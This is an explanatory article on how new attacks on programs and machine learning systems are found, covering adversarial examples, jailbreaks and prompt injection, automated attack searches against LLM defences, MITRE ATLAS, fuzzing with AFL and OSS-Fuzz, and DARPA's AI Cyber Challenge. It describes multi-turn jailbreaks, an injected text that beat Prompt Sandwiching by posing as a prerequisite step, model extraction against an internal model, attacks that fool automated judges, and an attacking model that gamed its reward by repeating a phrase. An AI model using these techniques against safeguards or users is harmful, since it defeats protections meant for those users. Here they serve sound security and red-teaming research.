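# How new attacks on machine learning and security systems are discovered

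## What an attack is, what makes one new, and how a search for one works

An adversarial attack is an input or action chosen to make a system fail in a way that serves the attacker. The target may be an ordinary program, a machine learning model, or a security product that combines the two. Criminals, researchers and the people who run the systems all look for attacks, largely by the same methods. Red teaming is attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

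### Two kinds of target

Suppose a program asks for a user's name and sets aside memory for sixteen characters, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. If someone enters twenty characters, the program writes the last four into whatever memory comes next. If that memory stores whether the user is an administrator, anyone can become one by entering a well-chosen name. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use, and the well-chosen name is an *exploit*, a working input or program that uses the flaw. A vulnerability is a *zero-day* as long as nobody who could repair the program knows about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. An exploit for such a vulnerability is also called a zero-day.

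Now take a classifier, a model that sorts inputs under labels, and let it be about as simple as one can be. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a picture by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the sum is above zero:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a cat has a sum of 0.5. An attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the sum by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1, to −0.5, and the label flips. No pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range, so a person would see the same cat. Real image classifiers are neural networks, but close to any given picture they behave enough like a sum for the attack to work, with the gradient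 (the slope of the score with respect to each pixel) in place of the weights.

The programmer can repair the first program with one line of code, but no single line can repair the classifier because its flaw lies in all the weights together. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give. Without such proofs, people use most defences because they appear to work.

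### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Flipping the cat's label is an example of *evasion*, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. In *poisoning*, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding chosen examples to the data. In *model extraction*, the attacker queries a model to work out its parameters or design.

The difficulty depends on how much access the attacker has. A white-box attacker has the target's internals, and in the toy case can read the 10,000 weights directly. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, and the kind of output matters a good deal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates systems that return numerical scores from systems that return only the final text or label. If the toy classifier returns scores, the attacker can recover the same weights by brightening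 one pixel at a time and noting how far the sum moves. This takes 10,001 queries, one for the original picture and one for each pixel. If the classifier returns only labels, a small change to a single pixel will usually leave the label unchanged.

Using those 10,001 queries to copy the model is called model extraction, and the attacker can then use the copy to plan an evasion in private. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, reports that Microsoft's red team did much the same in 2020 to an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to get the real model to approve requests it should have refused.

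A *threat model* is a written statement of such assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Claims of security mean little without one, but researchers disagree about how capable an attacker to assume. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and defend white-box tests as a check against the worst case. Nasr and colleagues also assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within a day, whereas a good cipher would withstand any existing computer. That standard seems right for judging whether a defence works at all. However, they say they did not set out to study what an attack costs, which may matter more to an owner who mainly fears petty criminals.

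For language models the threat model also separates two attacks that look alike on the page. In a *jailbreak* the user is the attacker, and gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection* the user is the victim. A third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, the model reads them in the course of its work, and it follows them against the user's intent. The danger grows when the model is an *agent*, one that acts through tools over many steps, because it can then send messages or delete files. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, the underlying fault is that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a command to the database. (They also speak of "direct" prompt injection, where the attacker is the user. Nasr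 and colleagues keep the term for attacks on the user, which is the clearer usage.)

### Three degrees of novelty

People say "new attack" of very different achievements, and it helps to grade them.

A *new instance* is another example of a known attack. Prompt Sandwiching, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model still acts on it. Their search program produced a text that got past this defence by presenting the malicious task as a step that had to come before the user's own. The text was new, but it used a trick that Nasr and colleagues describe as common.

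A *new method* is a better way to find instances. Crescendo, a jailbreak technique in the NIST taxonomy, starts with harmless-looking messages and works towards the forbidden request over several turns. The result is still a jailbreak, but the technique can produce any number of them. People first wrote the messages by hand, and now another language model can write them.

A *new class* is a kind of attack not seen before. Prompt injection through data was a new class when Kai Greshake and colleagues described it in 2023. Strangers had no way to reach a user's model until models began to read web pages and email on the user's behalf.

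The border between new and old attacks is not sharp. A database engineer could fairly call prompt injection an old class of attack in a new place. A workable test is whether a defender who knew all the earlier attacks would have had to rewrite the threat model. Crescendo required no rewrite, since it assumes a user with the same access as in any other jailbreak. Prompt injection required one because it introduced a different attacker, who can control material that the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues list that power for generative systems but not for the older predictive ones.

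### The search loop

Most searches for attacks share one structure, however new the attack is. Nasr and colleagues describe it for language models as a loop of four steps. The searcher *proposes* candidate inputs, *scores* each by trying it on the target, *selects* the most promising, and *updates* whatever produced the candidates, so that the next round starts with better ones. Nasr and colleagues give four versions of this loop for language models, which differ mainly in what the update changes. The loop also describes much of fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures.

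- In a gradient search the update changes the text itself. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known example, needs white-box access. It uses gradients to guess which tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to swap, tries the swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Text resists this more than pictures do, because a token cannot shift by a hundredth. In the usual setting the method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune an ending of only 20 tokens.
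- In reinforcement learning the proposer is a language model, and the update changes its weights. The version that Nasr and colleagues built gets five tries in a session, sees the target's response and a score after each, and runs 32 sessions on every sample before the training step.
- An evolutionary search leaves the weights alone and updates a pool of past attempts. A language model reads a selection from the pool, with the scores, and writes eight new candidates at a time. The good ones join the pool.
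- With human red-teamers the update happens in somebody's head. Contestants in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran typed a text, watched the agent's tool calls as it worked, learned whether the attack had succeeded, and revised.

Whether people or programs are better at finding attacks has varied with the target. In ordinary computer security, Nasr and colleagues recall, people with tools have found most of the important attacks, except where the problem reduces to a simple search, as in fuzzing or password cracking. With image classifiers, gradient-based programs that need little computation succeed far more reliably than any person could. Researchers then expected the same of language models, but as of October 2025 this had largely not happened, and skilled people still outdid the automated attacks.

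### The oracle

The scoring step depends on an *oracle*, the test that determines whether an attempt has succeeded. A search finds only what its oracle can detect, and a toy program shows how much an oracle can miss.

Suppose a bank's program takes a whole number, subtracts it from the customer's balance, and prints the fee as a share of the amount. A withdrawal of zero makes the program divide by zero and crash, and a withdrawal of minus 500 adds 500 to the balance. A tester feeds it 10,000 random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 and watches for crashes. On average about five of the inputs will be zero, so the tester will almost certainly find the first flaw. About 5,000 will be negative, and the tester will log them all as normal runs. If the oracle also checked that a withdrawal never raises the balance, the tester would find the second flaw within the first few inputs. More computing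 power would not help while the oracle checks only for crashes.

An oracle that answers only yes or no also gives a search little information about which failed attempts came closer. A four-dial lock with ten digits per dial can take 10,000 tries if it only opens or stays shut, but at most forty if each dial clicks at the right digit. In Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, yes-or-no feedback reduced the procedure to random guessing, and the target's numerical probabilities did not help either. They ended up showing the proposer the target's written reply and a 1-to-10 score from a separate language model.

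A search can raise a finer score without improving the attack. In one test, Nasr and colleagues rewarded their attacking model for raising the probability that the target would output a certain phrase. The attacker soon settled on repeating the phrase many times. This raised the score because language models tend to echo what they have just read, but it revealed almost nothing about the defence. Automated judges of harmful text are also learned models, so an attack can fool the judge instead of the target. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, and in their competition human judges settled appeals when the automatic check had failed.

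### The catalogues, and what they cannot show

Several public lists record attacks and flaws that somebody has already found. They differ in what they count.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the register of known vulnerabilities in particular products. Each entry gives a flaw a number and a short description, so that everyone who needs to patch it knows they are talking about the same flaw. The sixteen-character name field would fit the register well, unlike the cat classifier, which has no faulty line and no obvious corrected version.

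MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attackers' behaviour. Its ATT&CK catalogue covers ordinary computer systems and held 227 techniques for company networks in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). ATLAS, the counterpart for AI systems, sorts techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage and includes countermeasures and case studies of attacks on real systems. In ATLAS, MITRE also grades the evidence, labelling a technique "feasible" if it has worked only in research, according to the September 2025 release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

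In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They give each type of attack an identifier. They do not claim that the taxonomy is complete, and could hardly do so, since one preprint server alone received more than 11,000 works on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

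Such lists give people a common vocabulary and a minimum to test against. A system that fails against a listed attack is certainly vulnerable, but withstanding every listed attack doesn't show that a system is safe, partly because the lists keep growing. ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. By May 2026, CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases to keep pace. Some of the growth is surely cataloguers catching up with older work. Even so, a team that had tested its product against every technique on the September list would have covered only about two thirds of the May list.

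Passing tests against known attacks would also be weak evidence of security even if the lists of attacks never changed. In most engineering, tests support conclusions about later use because later use resembles the tests, but an attacker deliberately picks inputs that don't resemble them. The evidence is weaker still when defenders build or train a defence on known attacks and then measure it on more of the same, which Nasr and colleagues found to be common. They retested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Surviving a harder search for attacks is better evidence than surviving a fixed list, but in their words testing can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

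Formal verification would avoid this difficulty by proving a property for every possible input at once. Vassilev and colleagues report that its cost has limited it mostly to uses where regulators require it, and that extending it to today's large models needs more research. A proof also covers only the property someone wrote down, so proving that the bank's program never crashes would not stop it from accepting negative withdrawals.

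## Fuzzing: AFL and OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing takes its name from *fuzz*, a generator of random characters that Barton Miller and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin wrote in 1988. One of them had been working from home over a dial-up line during a storm, and noise on the line kept adding stray characters to his commands. He was surprised that these characters crashed the programs that received them.

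*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) measured how common such crashes were. Miller and his colleagues fed streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 standard programs, including editors, compilers and mail readers, on seven versions of UNIX. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung, depending on the machine. The researchers deliberately counted only crashes and endless loops as failures, so a program passed even if its output was nonsense. One of the most common causes of failure was an unchecked array length, the same fault as in the sixteen-character name field. Two networking programs crashed in the same input routine that the Internet worm of 1988 had used to spread.

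The paper came out in 1990, after reviews that *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) recalls as hostile and insulting. The 2021 study repeated the test on current systems and found failures in 12% of programs on Linux, 16% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD. Those rates were somewhat higher than in the group's studies of 1995, 2000 and 2006, although the list of programs had changed. Some of the flaws had been in the code for years, so almost anyone could have found them with a very crude search.

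Random characters don't get far into a program that expects structured input, however. In the 1995 study, the team sent random bytes to graphical programs, and most got no further than the code that checks incoming messages. When the team generated messages with valid fields, the tests reached deeper and found more flaws, but somebody first had to describe the message format to the generator. Coverage-guided fuzzing avoids much of that work by recording which parts of the program each input reaches and building on the inputs that reach new ones.

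### How AFL uses feedback

The best-known coverage-guided fuzzer is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), by Michal Zalewski. Volunteers maintain a successor called AFL++, and AFL++'s *Technical Details* preserves the description of the original. AFL repeats four steps:

1. It takes an input from a queue. At the start the queue holds only the *seeds*, sample files that the user supplies.
2. It mutates the input. The early changes are orderly: flipping bits one after another, adding small numbers, inserting values that often cause trouble, such as the largest possible integer. Later it stacks random changes on top of each other and splices pairs of inputs together.
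3. It runs the program on each mutant and records the route that execution takes through the code.
4. It adds the mutant to the queue if the route contains something new, and discards it otherwise.

The third step depends on *instrumentation*, a few extra instructions that AFL inserts at every branch point when it compiles the program. Each point has a random number. When execution reaches a point, the extra instructions combine its number with half the number of the previous point and add one to the corresponding cell of a 64-kilobyte table. A cell therefore stands for an *edge*, a jump from one particular point to another. Edges carry more information than points. The routes A-B-C-D-E and A-B-D-C-E visit the same five points but cross different edges, and security flaws tend to come from unexpected transitions. The halving distinguishes a jump from A to B from a jump from B to A. The scheme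 that Zalewski (2014) described to AFL's users in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious* had no halving, so both jumps landed in the same cell.

AFL also records roughly how many times execution crosses each edge, using ranges such as 4–7 or 32–127. An input that makes a loop run twice instead of once counts as new, but one that makes it run 48 times instead of 47 does not. Without these ranges, the queue would fill with inputs whose counts differ only trivially.

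New inputs join the queue without pushing out the old ones. Earlier fuzzers had often evolved one best input for maximum coverage, and in the tests that the AFL document describes, this did hardly better than blind fuzzing. A large queue lets the search explore features of a file format that could never occur together in one file. The document compares several rules for keeping inputs, on a program called GNU patch and with a dummy text file as the seed:

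| Rule for keeping a mutant | Edges reached |
|---|---|
| (seed file alone) | 163 |
| keep none (blind fuzzing, long run) | 265 |
| keep if it reaches a new block of code | 1,130 |
| keep if it crosses a new edge | 2,070 |
| keep if it crosses a new edge or changes the range of a count | 2,597 |

Blind fuzzing produced only the first four bytes of a valid patch file. With the full rule, AFL produced a patch with four sections without being given the file format. This evidence is limited because AFL's developer ran the test, it covered one program, and reaching code isn't the same as finding flaws in it. In a companion test with simpler mutations, the full rule led to one crash and the other rules to none.

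### Guessing four bytes

The arithmetic of a single check shows where the gain comes from. Many file formats begin with a fixed four-byte marker, and the program rejects any file without it. A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs on average

256⁴ = 4,294,967,296

tries, or about fifty days at a thousand runs a second. Now suppose the program checks one byte at a time, so that each correct byte leads to a new edge. The fuzzer keeps the input with the correct first byte and works on the second, and so on. Each byte takes 256 random tries on average, which makes

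4 × 256 = 1,024

tries, or about one second. This is the combination lock whose dials click.

The second figure assumes that the fuzzer is changing the right byte. If it picks a position at random in a 1,000-byte file, only one try in a thousand changes the byte that matters, and the total rises to about a million tries. That is still about 4,000 times fewer tries than blind guessing.

Coverage-guided fuzzing also depends on the program revealing partial success, and compiled programs usually don't. They typically compare a four-byte value in one instruction, so a guess with three correct bytes takes the same path as a guess with none. *AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes two remedies included in the tool. One rewrites the program at compile time so that it compares large values byte by byte. The other logs the values that the program compares, looks for one of them in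 the input, and replaces it with the value it was compared against. This can solve a four-byte check in a handful of runs, but it fails if the program transforms the input before comparing it. In the paper's experiments, each technique helped on some programs and hurt on others.

### Sanitizers

Coverage guides a fuzzer's search, but the fuzzer also needs an oracle to detect bugs. Crashes are a poor oracle because many memory errors don't cause one. In the name-field example, a twenty-character name makes its owner an administrator, and the program keeps running.

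A *sanitizer* is a set of checks that the compiler adds to a test version of a program to stop it as soon as such an error occurs. The most widely used one, AddressSanitizer, surrounds each variable and each block of allocated memory with forbidden zones. Before every read or write, the added code checks whether the address is in one of these zones. The seventeenth character of the name would land in one, and the program would halt and report the line responsible. The check works only if the name and the administrator flag are separate variables, because AddressSanitizer leaves no gap between the fields of a single record. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) reports an average slowdown of 73%, which testers gladly accept, although few people would accept it in a finished product.

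Other sanitizers catch reads of memory the program never filled and operations whose result the C language leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow. All of these are errors in almost any program, so a sanitizer can detect them without a description of what the program is for. Because sanitizers check only for such general errors, they would not flag the bank program that accepts a withdrawal of minus 500.

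### OSS-Fuzz and its record

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to fuzz open-source software continuously and for free. It runs AFL++ and two similar fuzzers, with sanitizers, on a large pool of machines. A project's maintainers supply a *harness*, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the project's code in the right form. OSS-Fuzz then builds the latest version every day, tests it, and reports any bugs it finds.

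*OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported that after five months the service covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. The latest official count, in Google's *OSS-Fuzz* documentation, is from May 2025, when the service had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) mentions only "tens of thousands of bugs" in July 2026, when Google began to attach patches written by a language-model agent to some reports. It puts the rate of false alarms near zero, which is Google's own figure but plausible, because every report includes an input that makes the program fail.

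These totals do not count the bugs the service has missed. *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, an article from GitHub's security team, examines three projects in which researchers found flaws after years of fuzzing.

In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the media framework of a popular Linux desktop. GStreamer had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years, but it had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL has 139 fuzzers, and fuzzing reaches 93% of the code in the compression library bzip2.

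Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, appeared better tested, with 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. But the document viewer that uses Poppler also loads a library for an older format, DjVu, which the OSS-Fuzz build left out. The researcher found a critical flaw in that library, which came by default with millions of systems. Testers of Exiv2, which handles the descriptive data in image files, had concentrated on the code that reads files and neglected the code that writes them. Researchers were still reporting vulnerabilities in Exiv2 more than three years after it joined OSS-Fuzz.

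In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) followed 342 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz for up to eight years to see whether harnesses become less effective as the software around them changes. Coverage stayed fairly stable, and old harnesses kept finding bugs. However, about 5% of fuzz targets, the individual entry points in a harness, lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. New features and new input checks were common causes.

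The two accounts are compatible because of how OSS-Fuzz computes coverage. As Görz and colleagues point out, it counts only lines that some fuzz target could reach in the compiled build. A library outside the build, like the one for DjVu, therefore cannot lower the percentage. A stable percentage shows that a harness still covers the code it used to, which may have been too little from the start.

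Harnesses can also contain mistakes. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses that led to 53 proposed repairs. The projects or the auditors had merged or verified 45 of them. The work also exposed two flaws in the tested software, one of them a 25-year-old error in OpenSSL. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reports that Google had earlier used a language model to write new fuzz targets, which uncovered 26 vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenSSL for two decades.

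Fuzzing can miss bugs even with full coverage. In an example from GitHub, a function divides by a number that depends on the input. Fuzzing ran the function 1,910 times, executing the division each time, without hitting the one value that makes the divisor zero. GitHub's remedy is to treat ranges of an important variable as separate branches, so that the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach a new range. Other bugs need an input larger than two gigabytes, but fuzzers commonly limit inputs to about one megabyte. Still others take hours to trigger, but a fuzzer allows each run only a few milliseconds. For these bugs, GitHub uses other methods, including having people read the code, which language models have since started doing as well.

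### Estimating what is left

Miller and colleagues wrote in 1989 that they could not estimate how many bugs remained in a program. Ecologists who trap insects in a forest have a similar problem estimating how many species they have missed. Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) applied the ecologists' statistics to fuzzing, treating each test input as a trapped insect and each behaviour of the program, such as a particular route through the code, as a species.

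The central tool is an estimate that Alan Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a fuzzer has run n inputs, each showing one behaviour, and f₁ of those behaviours have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input shows a behaviour not seen before is then about

f₁ / n

If one of the n inputs, picked at random, had come last, it would have shown something new only if no other input had shown the same behaviour. Exactly f₁ of the inputs meet this condition, so the estimate is f₁/n. With n = 1,000,000 and f₁ = 40, that is 1 in 25,000.

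The estimate can be made without knowing how many behaviours the program has. If every undiscovered flaw would show up as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input reveals a flaw is also at most 1 in 25,000. This risk is larger than it sounds, because fuzzers run quickly. At a thousand runs a second, the first million inputs take under seventeen minutes, and the fuzzer can then expect another new behaviour within about 25 seconds. A tester can use the estimate to decide when to stop, but only after multiplying it by the number of further runs that somebody might make.

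The formula also assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed source, as Miller's random characters were. AFL violates this assumption because each input it keeps changes what it tries next and can make a hidden flaw easier to reach. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop far too early, because reaching the intended level of safety could take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes corrected estimates, but these still apply to the fuzzer's next input, not an attacker's.

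### Why more machines find few new flaws

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how additional computing power affects the discovery of flaws. They ran two coverage-guided fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. With twice as many machines, the fuzzers found the same flaws in half the time. But finding linearly more new flaws in the same amount of time required exponentially more machines. For example, each additional flaw found in a day of fuzzing might require doubling the number of machines.

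A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a machine runs a million inputs a day, and that one input in a million triggers a program's most common flaw, one in two million the next most common, one in four million the one after that, and so on. On average, one machine finds the first flaw in a day. Finding the second in the same time takes two machines, the third takes four, and the tenth takes 512. Doubling to 1,024 machines halves the average time to find each of those ten flaws, but adds only the eleventh to those expected within a day.

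The result depends on flaws varying in rarity this way, with many much rarer than those already found. If all the remaining flaws were equally rare, doubling the machines would nearly double the number found until few were left. Böhme and Falk observed the exponential pattern in their measurements and then gave a probabilistic explanation. The pattern describes the software they tested and may not hold for every program. They also assumed that machines can share the work without overhead. With real overhead, finding each new flaw would take even more machines.

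The most important assumption is that the fuzzer stays the same. A new harness, a new way of splitting comparisons or a new sanitizer can let the fuzzer often trigger a flaw it used to trigger rarely, or detect one it could not detect before, and then the count has to start again. This is consistent with the flaws that OSS-Fuzz missed, which people found by looking at code its harnesses did not reach.

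The result is mildly encouraging for defenders. In the toy case, an attacker with the same fuzzer and ten times as many machines would find only about three more flaws in a day, because a tenfold increase is a little more than three doublings. But one flaw may be enough for a break-in, and an attacker with a better idea would not need extra machines.

### Comparing implementations

*Differential testing* can catch errors such as the negative withdrawal even when nobody has written down the rule they break. The tester gives the same input to two or more programs that should do the same job and checks whether their results differ. If one bank's program accepts a withdrawal of minus 500 and a second bank's program refuses it, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can work out which.

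William McKeeman described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), using C compilers as his main example. Yang, Chen and colleagues later applied it on a larger scale in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared what the compiled programs printed. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs, an error that checking for crashes would miss. Much of the effort went into avoiding false alarms. The C language does not specify the result of some operations, so compilers may legitimately differ on them, and the generator had to avoid those operations.

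Disagreements can also be security flaws in themselves. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate meant to prove the site's identity. In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014) combined parts of real certificates into millions of odd ones and ran them through several libraries that perform this check. They found 208 kinds of discrepancy, in which one library accepted a certificate that another rejected. Some of these would have let an attacker impersonate any website to users of the faulty library.

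Differential testing misses errors that the programs share. Even programs written separately can share errors, because different people make mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

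### From code to neural networks

The oracle problem is harder for neural networks, because a network doesn't crash on a strange picture and nobody can write down the rule that separates pictures of cats from all others. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied differential testing to neural networks in *DeepXplore*. For each of five datasets (handwritten digits, everyday photographs, driving scenes and two kinds of malware), they took three networks that did the same job and searched for inputs on which they disagreed.

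Waiting for random pictures to cause disagreement would be slow, so they used gradients. The search starts with an input on which all three networks agree, picks one network to lead astray, and changes the input step by step to increase

(the other networks' confidence in the original label) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated)

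where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. At every step a constraint keeps the input realistic. A picture may only become lighter or darker, for example, or have a small area covered. The search found thousands of wrong answers, including driving models that would have steered towards a guard rail, and on average it took about a second per input on a laptop. The first two terms supply the oracle. The third is the counterpart of AFL's coverage.

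Ordinary code coverage doesn't help in testing a neural network, because a single image already runs every line of the code that multiplies the weights. Pei and colleagues instead proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. They reported that optimizing for neuron coverage made the generated inputs more varied, and other researchers soon built testing tools based on the measure and refinements of it.

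The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weaker than it looks. A test cannot reveal a flaw in a line it never runs, so reaching new code is useful. But every image passes through the whole network, and an error usually comes from many weights acting together. Knowing that a neuron once crossed a threshold is little help in predicting how it will behave in combination with the others.

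Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term to existing attack algorithms that rewards activating more neurons, and checked whether the resulting test sets got better. As coverage rose, the sets got worse in all three respects examined. They found fewer errors, their pictures looked less natural, and the wrong answers they produced clustered on fewer labels. Another way of raising coverage might do less damage, so the experiment does not prove that neuron coverage is worthless. But it does undermine the assumption that testers should try to raise coverage, as the third term in DeepXplore does.

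No single measure has replaced neuron coverage. Some researchers have revised the idea. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2019) had already suggested measuring how far a test input's activations lie from those of the training examples. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) looks at how the outputs of a whole layer vary together instead of counting neurons one by one. Others don't use the network's internal activity at all. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) found that the variety of images in a test set was a far better predictor than coverage of how many faults the set would reveal.

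The network's uncertainty about an input is a still simpler signal that works well for choosing which inputs to check first. *DeepGini* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2020) scores an input as 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to label i. With two labels, a split of 0.98 to 0.02 scores about 0.04 and an even split scores 0.5, so the tester checks the even split first. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, trained 32,200 models and confirmed that this score beats both neuron coverage and surprise. Sorting inputs by their highest label probability alone did equally well.

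Such scores help a team sort ordinary inputs, but they are less useful against an attacker, who can make a network confidently wrong. If the attacker on the toy cat classifier changes each pixel by 0.02 instead of 0.01, the sum falls to −1.5 instead of −0.5. Both answers are wrong, but the one at −1.5 is further from the boundary, so a tester who looks only at uncertain cases would miss it.

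## Machines that find and patch flaws: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge addressed two limits of OSS-Fuzz: nobody can count the flaws it misses, and for most of its history people have had to write the repairs. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the challenge from 2023 to August 2025, with $29.5 million in prizes. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew most of what there was to find. The competing systems had to find, prove and patch those flaws without human help.

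Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of it in *SoK*, based on the contest database and the code of all seven systems. They include members of three competing teams, including the winning team, and of the company that organised the contest, so they are not neutral.

### The contest and its scoring

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. The organisers locked the teams out of their cloud accounts at the start. Each system could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. It received 53 challenges, several at a time, built from projects such as the network analyser Wireshark. In a *full scan* the system searched a whole project, and in a *delta scan* it looked only for flaws that a particular code change had introduced or exposed.

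The 48 scored challenges came with harnesses, so the systems had to write inputs but not harnesses. The challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers modelled most of these on old flaws but wrote them by hand, because a language model might have memorised a published flaw along with its fix.

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a system could submit four things:

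- A *proof of vulnerability*, an input that reliably makes the program fail, earned 2 points.
- A patch earned 6 points if it removed the flaw and the program still passed its functional tests.
- A correct verdict on a warning from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, earned 1 point. Five of the 13 warnings were false.
- A *bundle* stated which proof, patch and warning belonged together. A correct one earned half the value of its proof and patch again, plus up to 3 points for including a warning. An incorrect one lost points.

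Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value steadily, down to half at the deadline. The score for each challenge was then

(1 − (1 − r)⁴) × (proofs + patches + verdicts + bundles)

where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. The penalty for guessing was mild. With half its submissions wrong, a system kept about 94% of its points.

A patch also had to withstand every proof of the same flaw from any team or from the organisers, a harder test than checking the patch only against the input that had prompted it. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) pointed out that a team could therefore lose points because of a rival's proofs.

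### How ATLANTIS handles a project

Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the challenge with a system called ATLANTIS. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three bug-finding subsystems: one for C, one for Java, and one called Multilang for both. The subsystems share little, so a fault in one should not stop the others.

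When a challenge arrives, a manager program compiles the project in several versions, counts its harnesses and sets a budget. For C code, ATLANTIS then runs AFL++ and two other general-purpose fuzzers side by side, because each does well on different programs. Another component collects their inputs, drops the redundant ones and passes the useful ones back to all the fuzzers.

Language models help when mutation stops making progress. For example, a program that unpacks archives might check a file's name before decoding it, so that an encoded name can lead outside the intended folder. A fuzzer may get no signal that it has half of the right encoding, but a model that has read the code can write the whole name at once. Some of the models in ATLANTIS write seeds, or scripts that generate them. Others infer the input format from the harness, where a wrong guess only wastes time. The most autonomous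 ones trace a path from the harness to a suspicious piece of code and write an input meant to trigger the flaw. If that input fails, the fuzzers can still use it as a seed, because it may be nearly right.

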